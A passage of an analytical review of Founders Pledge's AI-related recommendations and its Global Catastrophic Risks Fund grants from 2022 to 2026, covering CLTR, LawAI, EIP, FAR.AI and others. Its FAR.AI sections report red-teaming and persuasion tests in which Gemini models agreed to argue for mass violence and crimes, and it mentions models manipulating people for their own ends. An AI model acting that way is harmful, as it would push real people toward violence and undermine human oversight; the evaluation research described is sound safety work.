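CLTR had nine staff and planned to have fifteen by 2025. Founders Pledge did not state a budget for the expansion. If each new post cost $150,000 a year, six would cost $900,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round for the second half of 2023 listed $829,000 for CLTR, almost enough to cover the first year. CLTR would need further funding each year to keep the new staff, so it could still have used members' gifts, but Founders Pledge's page does not mention what other funders were likely to give.

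CLTR has since moved further into public campaigning. By 2026 it was building up polling and media work, with help from a Founders Pledge grant, to defend the UK's AI safety institutions as political support for them weakened. Such a campaign can be more visible than private advice to officials, but its effect on policy is no easier to measure.

### Who gets the credit for a policy change

Founders Pledge calls CLTR's record of influencing UK policy "proven". For the defence strategy, its evidence is that CLTR advised the ministry, which adopted many of the recommendations. A donor also needs to know what the ministry would have written without CLTR.

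If the strategy had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning extreme risks without CLTR's advice, and the advice raised that to 90 per cent, CLTR added 20 percentage points. If the chance was already 89 per cent without the advice, CLTR added one point. The published strategy and a list of the recommendations that the ministry adopted would look the same in both cases.

The effect may well be smaller than it looks. Officials tend to consult experts whose views they already find sensible, so they may have agreed with the advice before they received it. Several organisations may also have recommended the same thing. If five did, each could truthfully report that the ministry had taken its advice, and a donor who added up their claims would count one change five times. But an adviser can also have an effect that leaves no public trace, for example by talking officials out of a bad idea.

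A mention of extreme risk in a defence strategy reduces danger only if it changes what the ministry buys, tests or deploys. Founders Pledge was more cautious about this gap between wording and practice in 2020, when it assessed CSET's part in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

Founders Pledge could get better evidence by comparing drafts from before and after CLTR's advice, asking officials what changed their minds, or identifying adopted recommendations that nobody else had made. It could also report which recommendations the ministry rejected. The change to the National Security Risk Assessment is the most promising case to check because it is so specific. It might also matter because a longer horizon makes rare disasters harder to ignore. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 2 per cent chance over two years and nearly 5 per cent over five.

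### Legal expertise and the education of funders

LawAI is a think tank that studies how law can deal with AI, advises policymakers on drafting rules and trains legal professionals. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* argues that lawmakers lack the specialist knowledge to regulate a complex technology that changes quickly, and that they need lawyers to make rules precise, clear and able to survive a challenge in court. This is a plausible bottleneck, since a vague definition may let the most dangerous systems fall outside a law, and courts may strike down a badly drafted one.

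There is much less evidence that LawAI relieves this shortage. Founders Pledge reports that people trained by LawAI have gone on to influential posts, and that LawAI has given valuable guidance to national and international policymakers. It names none of the people, laws or policymakers, perhaps partly for confidentiality, so readers cannot check the claims or compare them with CLTR's. LawAI thought a shortage of operations staff was limiting the rest of its work.

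*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on LawAI's website, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, meaning that a company would have to pay even if it had not been careless. It also recommends easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars. Strict liability directly addresses the incentive problem in Barnes's report by making companies pay for damage that would otherwise fall on others. Compulsory insurance helps when the damage exceeds what a company can afford. Neither works well against a catastrophe that is too large for any insurer to cover or that leaves nobody to sue.

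EIP tries to influence the institutions that will shape AI, including large technology companies, governments and international bodies. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes its efforts to build coalitions between "factions" in the AI world, connect AI companies with safety researchers, and commission reports on institutions such as the US National Security Council. EIP also teaches donors about AI and recommends where they should give, so it is partly a donor adviser, like Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge believed no other organisation was trying both to engage large mainstream donors and to improve communication between separate groups of funders.

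A small organisation could have a large effect this way. EIP had held a workshop for AI funders with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, and the participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. If the workshop led them to move even 1 per cent of $200 million to better projects, it would have redirected $2 million. But these budgets show only how much money EIP might influence. Founders Pledge does not mention a donor who changed a grant because of the workshop, or an institution that changed a policy because of EIP. The rest of its case is mostly aims and plans, including a series of six sessions for donors and research on how the 2024 elections might affect US policy on AI. This evidence supports Founders Pledge's statement that EIP "has the potential" to influence major actors.

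### FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a research organisation with a base in Berkeley, is the only one of the four whose main work is technical. Its research aims to make AI systems robust, align them with human values and test them reliably. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* argues that companies underinvest in safety because it is a public good that benefits everyone, while better capabilities earn a profit for the company that develops them.

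The page links to two examples of FAR.AI's research. One found weaknesses in Go-playing programs that could beat the best human players, and a person went on to defeat such a program. This shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still fail badly against an opponent who knows its weak point. The other was a red-teaming exercise on GPT-4, in which researchers looked for ways to make the model misbehave. FAR.AI had also brought Western and Chinese scientists together to discuss AI safety and run workshops for researchers.

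Founders Pledge states that this work influenced research at major AI companies, but does not name the companies or explain what they changed. It also claims that FAR.AI "stands out" against other giving opportunities, but does not show the comparison. Still, outsiders can read the research and try to reproduce it, which makes its quality easier to judge than that of private policy advice.

FAR.AI later disclosed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then cut the model's compliance with requests on such topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, which made a grant to FAR.AI in 2026. FAR.AI's influence here is easier to credit than influence on a government's strategy, because FAR.AI reported a particular fault and there are measurements from before and after Google responded. Google might eventually have found the fault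 itself, so FAR.AI may only have sped up the repair.

FAR.AI's finances have changed even more. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025 to expand technical research, start an internship and fellowship programme, and set up a governance team. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, presents the new money as diversified funding that will protect its independence. The total probably includes Open Philanthropy's grant, which would account for up to 95 per cent of it. FAR.AI hopes to make three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028.

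FAR.AI also gives money to other researchers. *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety* describes a programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. The programme considers researchers only if established experts nominate them, because FAR.AI has limited capacity to evaluate applications. A member who now gives to FAR.AI's general budget is in much the same position as a donor to CSET in 2021. Founders Pledge's original page does not take the new funding into account, so it cannot show that FAR.AI needs the money more than others do.

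## From a list of charities to grants by a fund, 2022 to 2026

A member who follows a published recommendation may rely on a case two years out of date, as with FAR.AI. In a pooled fund, members give first and the managers decide later where the money would do the most good. Founders Pledge opened its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) in October 2022.

### How the fund works

Christian Ruhl, a Founders Pledge researcher and the fund's first manager, announced the fund in *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022), published under the name christian.r. The fund would focus on risks affected by international stability and great-power relations. Ruhl also pitched it to people who do not share the longtermist views behind Halstead's 2019 report, since a nuclear war or a pandemic would kill people alive today.

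This focus shaped the fund's early AI grants, which dealt with how states might use AI. One went to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for a year's work on an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. In December 2024, the fund and a group of donors pooled $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to work on AI competition between the United States and China, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*.

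The managers are usually members of the research team. They review grants every quarter and can pay sooner in urgent cases. Founders Pledge takes nothing from contributions for overheads. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists what the managers consider, including counterfactual impact, funding gaps, the strength of the organisation and the risk of doing harm. They also make "hits-based bets", grants that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal.

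Recommendations move money slowly because researchers have to investigate an organisation and write up the case, and then each member has to decide whether to give. A fund can move faster because it already holds the money. It can also pay for projects too small or too brief to justify a published recommendation, or start new ones.

So far the GCR Fund has used this advantage sparingly. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* shows that the fund received $8.25 million that year and granted $1.68 million, about 20 per cent as much. Much of the money arrived late in the year, but the fund still held $7.46 million in early December. It contributed about 13 per cent of that balance to the AI grants announced for the first half of 2026. A manager may be right to wait for a better opportunity, but a donor who chose the fund for its speed could reasonably ask why so much was unspent.

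Donors also give up their choice of recipient. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Funds*, they cannot take a contribution back or move it to another account. They also see less of the reasoning behind grants. Founders Pledge's page on CSET set out the evidence for the centre and listed open questions, while a blog post covers each of the 2026 AI grants in about a paragraph, without budgets, rejected alternatives or a list of doubts.

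### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

Founders Pledge provided $1.86 million to start the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies dangers from new military technologies. This was its largest known commitment in this area at the time, and the money did not come from the fund. The lab is separate from CHAI, which is at the same university.

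Founders Pledge's *Research database* dates the recommendation to 4 October 2022, about three weeks before Ruhl announced the fund. The accounts also rule out the fund as the source of the seed money. It had granted about $1.9 million by the end of 2024, including $322,170 in 2023. That leaves less than $1.6 million for all other grants up to then, and none of the 2025 grants went to the lab. Individual members probably supplied the seed money, though Founders Pledge names no donor. According to Founders Pledge, the lab later received separate, targeted grants from the fund.

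Much of the lab's work involves AI, mostly as part of a weapon or military system. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* cites earlier work by the lab's scholars with the US State Department on AI in nuclear command systems, and with a UN institute on ways for countries to build trust over military AI. It also cites a war-gaming project on nuclear stability, and research in which the lab's head, Andrew Reddie, criticised policymakers for exaggerating trends in hypersonic missiles.

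Some later work was closer to the concerns of Barnes's 2024 report. That year the lab presented what Founders Pledge calls the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI companies evade US export controls on advanced chips. It also published research on gaps in the governance of the most capable AI models. But nuclear risk has remained central to the lab's work. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the lab to draw up options for making AI safer in nuclear operations.

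Ruhl wrote the recommendation and then joined the lab's advisory board to help keep the lab to its mission. Founders Pledge disclosed this. The seat gave Founders Pledge a closer view of the lab than most donors get, but it also tied the fund's manager to an organisation the fund could support.

### The 2025 grants

The fund made ten grants in 2025, seven of which concerned AI. Six of the ten paid for unofficial diplomacy, often called Track II dialogue, in which retired officials and outside experts talk when governments find it hard to.

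| Grantee | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | $250,000 | AI governance talks between experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI, and on AI and biology |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | AI and biosecurity expertise in the US government |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on highly advanced AI |
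| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 stories on AI and a journalist's salary for a year |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control specialists about AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefings for US officials, drawing on US-China talks about AI |
| Two policy institutes, working jointly | $400,000 | How to end a nuclear war |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US-China-Russia talks, mainly on nuclear weapons |
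| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Nuclear diplomacy |

The seven AI grants add up to $990,000, or 59 per cent of the total. This includes the grants to INHR and the Institute for Progress, which combine AI with biological risk. Without them, the share falls to 38 per cent. None of the ten grants paid for technical safety research or for testing AI models.

Talks of this kind cost little compared with the damage they might prevent, and Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give a total of only $1 million to $4 million a year to such diplomacy involving the US. But the results are very hard to observe, because when a crisis passes quietly, nobody can easily tell whether a conversation between retired officials contributed.

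### Five AI grants in 2026

In 2026 the fund shifted its grants toward work on AI models themselves. Its managers had also changed. Libbie Prescott, who led the programme in 2025, no longer appeared on the team page by mid-2026. Sammy Martin, who joined in 2025 after working on forecasting catastrophic AI risks, wrote the account of the new grants.

Martin argued that regulators were gaining the authority to test advanced models before they had the means to do it well, and that the institutions doing the testing could lose political support. Three grants addressed the first problem and two addressed the second. The amounts below are the ones Founders Pledge announced.

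| Recipient | From the fund | From the Founders Pledge community | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | Tests of manipulation by AI models, for the EU AI Office's consortium |
| Apart Research | $100,000 | $100,000 | A team producing measures of manipulation for the same office |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | – | A public dashboard of model test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | $100,000 | – | Polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
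| Future Matters | $301,600 | – | Coordination among about 130 policy organisations |
| **Total** | **$964,600** | **$200,000** | |

These grants total $1,164,600. Model evaluation received $763,000 (about 66 per cent), and coordination and advocacy received $401,600 (about 34 per cent). Martin wrote that the fund had directed "over $1M" to AI projects, which is correct only if the community's $200,000 is included.

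The fund's own list of grants differs slightly, showing $295,960 for Future Matters and a grant date in July, just outside the half-year. The exchange rate may explain the difference in amount, because Future Matters is based in Berlin and the list converts some payments from other currencies.

### FAR.AI's persuasion test

The main evidence for the largest grant is FAR.AI's research on persuasion, which shows that Google's Gemini would argue for mass violence. Gemini's compliance later fell, and Founders Pledge credits FAR.AI for this, but the fall had been reversed by the time of the grant.

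*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) measured whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The model under test had instructions to argue for a statement, and a second model played a person who disagreed with it, starting with a belief of between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model read the conversation and judged whether the latest message was an attempt at persuasion. The 600 statements ranged from harmless facts to incitement to serious crimes. The automated judgements agreed closely with those of people.

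Measuring attempts is practical because nobody can ethically test whether an AI system can recruit real people to terrorism. It also exposed a gap in the companies' safeguards. Models that refused almost every direct request for help with a crime would often agree to persuade someone else to commit it.

The Gemini result comes from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, which FAR.AI published in August 2025. They had told Google what they found, and Google had started work on the problem. The latest version of Gemini 2.5 was then more than 50 points less likely to argue for extreme positions than earlier versions.

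Six months later, FAR.AI tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder and torture, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none. When the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which described the exercise as a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75 per cent of the time. Across a year of Gemini Pro releases, the compliance rate rose and fell with no overall trend.

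According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors, but found no evidence that it was better at manipulation. Kowal and colleagues think it probably was better, because the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled. Some of the error bars cover almost the whole chart, so Google's data are too imprecise to show whether the model was better.

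FAR.AI published the reversal in February 2026, four months before the date the fund gives for its grant, but Founders Pledge mentions only the earlier improvement in its account. The omission matters because Founders Pledge cited the improvement as evidence that FAR.AI's work changes what companies do. The change was real but did not last into the next major model. GPT and Claude improved over the same period, which suggests that companies can fix the problem if they keep working on it.

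The reversal strengthens the case for the grant. Anyone who had checked Gemini only once, in August 2025, would have thought the problem nearly solved. Regulators need someone to repeat the tests on every new release, and FAR.AI had already shown that it would publish an unwelcome result. Others can also use its method. Begmuratov (2026) ran part of the test on four open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that they argued for conspiracy theories 85 to 100 per cent of the time.

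It is less clear how much the test reveals about losing control of AI, the danger that first drew Founders Pledge to the field, because the models were following instructions. Kowal and colleagues say that a system manipulating people for its own ends, perhaps after gaining their trust over months, would be a different problem. They regard their test as a first check, reasoning that a model that will undermine human control when asked has weak safeguards.

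It is also unclear whether FAR.AI needed the money. The $500,000 was less than 2 per cent of the Open Philanthropy grant it had received nine months earlier. But the new grant was for a particular project with a deadline, and FAR.AI may have committed its other money elsewhere. Founders Pledge does not say whether the tests would have gone ahead without the new grant.

### The European deadline and a common format

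Founders Pledge justified the grants to FAR.AI and Apart Research partly by their timing. The EU AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge thought the office lacked the ways of measuring manipulation that it would need to exercise them. The fund's later grant listings do not show whether the powers took effect as planned or whether the office has used the funded tests.

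The schedule was tight in any case, since the fund dates both grants to June, at most two months before the deadline. Apart's task force was due to run for six months, so it would have had to begin by early February to finish in time. The grant either supported work already under way or paid for work that would finish after the deadline. Late work could still be useful, because a regulator needs good tests as long as it has enforcement powers.

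The $63,000 grant for the EvalEval Coalition is the easiest of the five to defend. The coalition, which has 400 members, has designed a standard way to record test results, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted it. The grant pays for Eval Cards, a dashboard that lets policymakers compare results across models and companies. FAR.AI's retest shows why they need it. Gemini 3 Pro argued for harmful positions about 90 per cent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on its high one, so a table that gave either figure without the setting would mislead readers. Donors can also check whether the dashboard exists and whether anyone uses it, a kind of check that most policy grants don't allow.

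### Paying for coordination and advocacy

Future Matters runs groups through which policy organisations share information and plan joint responses. To show why these groups are needed, Martin cites the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, when dozens of organisations each worked out a response alone, duplicated effort and contradicted one another in public.

The grant comes to about $2,300 for each of the 130 organisations. If a day of a policy specialist's time costs $500, the grant pays for itself once each organisation saves five days. The organisations could share the cost themselves, but each has a reason to let the others pay, which is a good argument for an outside funder. Two international groups have already moved to Future Matters after their previous organisers could no longer sustain them, which is some evidence of demand.

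Coordination also has drawbacks. Contradictory messages sometimes reflect honest disagreement about what governments should do, and organizations that all give the same advice may all make the same mistake. Martin's account omits these drawbacks.

The case for CLTR's grant is that defending Britain's AI safety institutions costs far less than rebuilding them. That is plausible, but Founders Pledge gives no figure for either cost and does not estimate how likely the institutions are to survive without the campaign. CLTR had already placed stories in national newspapers and on BBC radio, which shows it can get attention.

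### Later grants and other AI grantees

The fund made three more grants in October 2026, totaling $250,000. One, for $100,000, continues a series of meetings on AI and nuclear risk with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute. The other two concern conflict in space. The fund has continued to support work on great-power conflict alongside the grants for testing models. Martin had promised further posts, including one on how advanced AI could help reduce the risks it creates. The headlines in Founders Pledge's *Latest news* in autumn 2026 include none of these posts and no results from the five grants.

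Founders Pledge's database of grantees includes several other organisations that work on AI:

- **Institute for Progress:** the 2025 grant in the table above, which paid for a 15-month placement in the US government, according to Founders Pledge.
- **International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence (IASEAI):** Founders Pledge funds it to connect researchers, policy groups and industry.
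- **Center for Responsible Innovation:** Founders Pledge supports its efforts to turn ideas about AI governance into policies for the US Congress.

The entries for IASEAI and the Center for Responsible Innovation do not say whether the money came from the GCR Fund or from members.

### What outside reviewers think

Few people outside Founders Pledge have published a judgement on these organisations. Giving What We Can accepts donations for the GCR Fund but no longer recommends it, for the same reason it dropped CHAI.

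Michael Dickens, an individual donor, reviewed 28 organisations in 2024 and came to very different conclusions from Founders Pledge. Dickens would not fund CLTR or CSET, but would support CHAI with a lot more money to give. Dickens's top candidates included PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. The 28 did not include FAR.AI or the other three groups that received AI grants in the first half of 2026.

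Much of the disagreement is about strategy. Dickens preferred advocacy to research and wanted to support groups that prioritised the risk of extinction and were willing to oppose AI companies. Dickens also distrusted Open Philanthropy's judgement on AI policy and so treated its support for a charity as a mild warning, whereas Founders Pledge had relied on it as a good sign when making its first recommendations.

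The review relied on public information, which puts organisations like CLTR at a disadvantage. Readers replied that CLTR's value lies mainly in private advice to officials, and that policy groups often cannot discuss their best work. Dickens had not sent drafts to the organisations and later corrected a mistake about one of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's assessors took the opposite view of CLTR that year and backed a large grant to it. CLTR's later public campaigning is closer to what Dickens wanted to fund, so the 2024 verdict may not apply to the 2026 grant.
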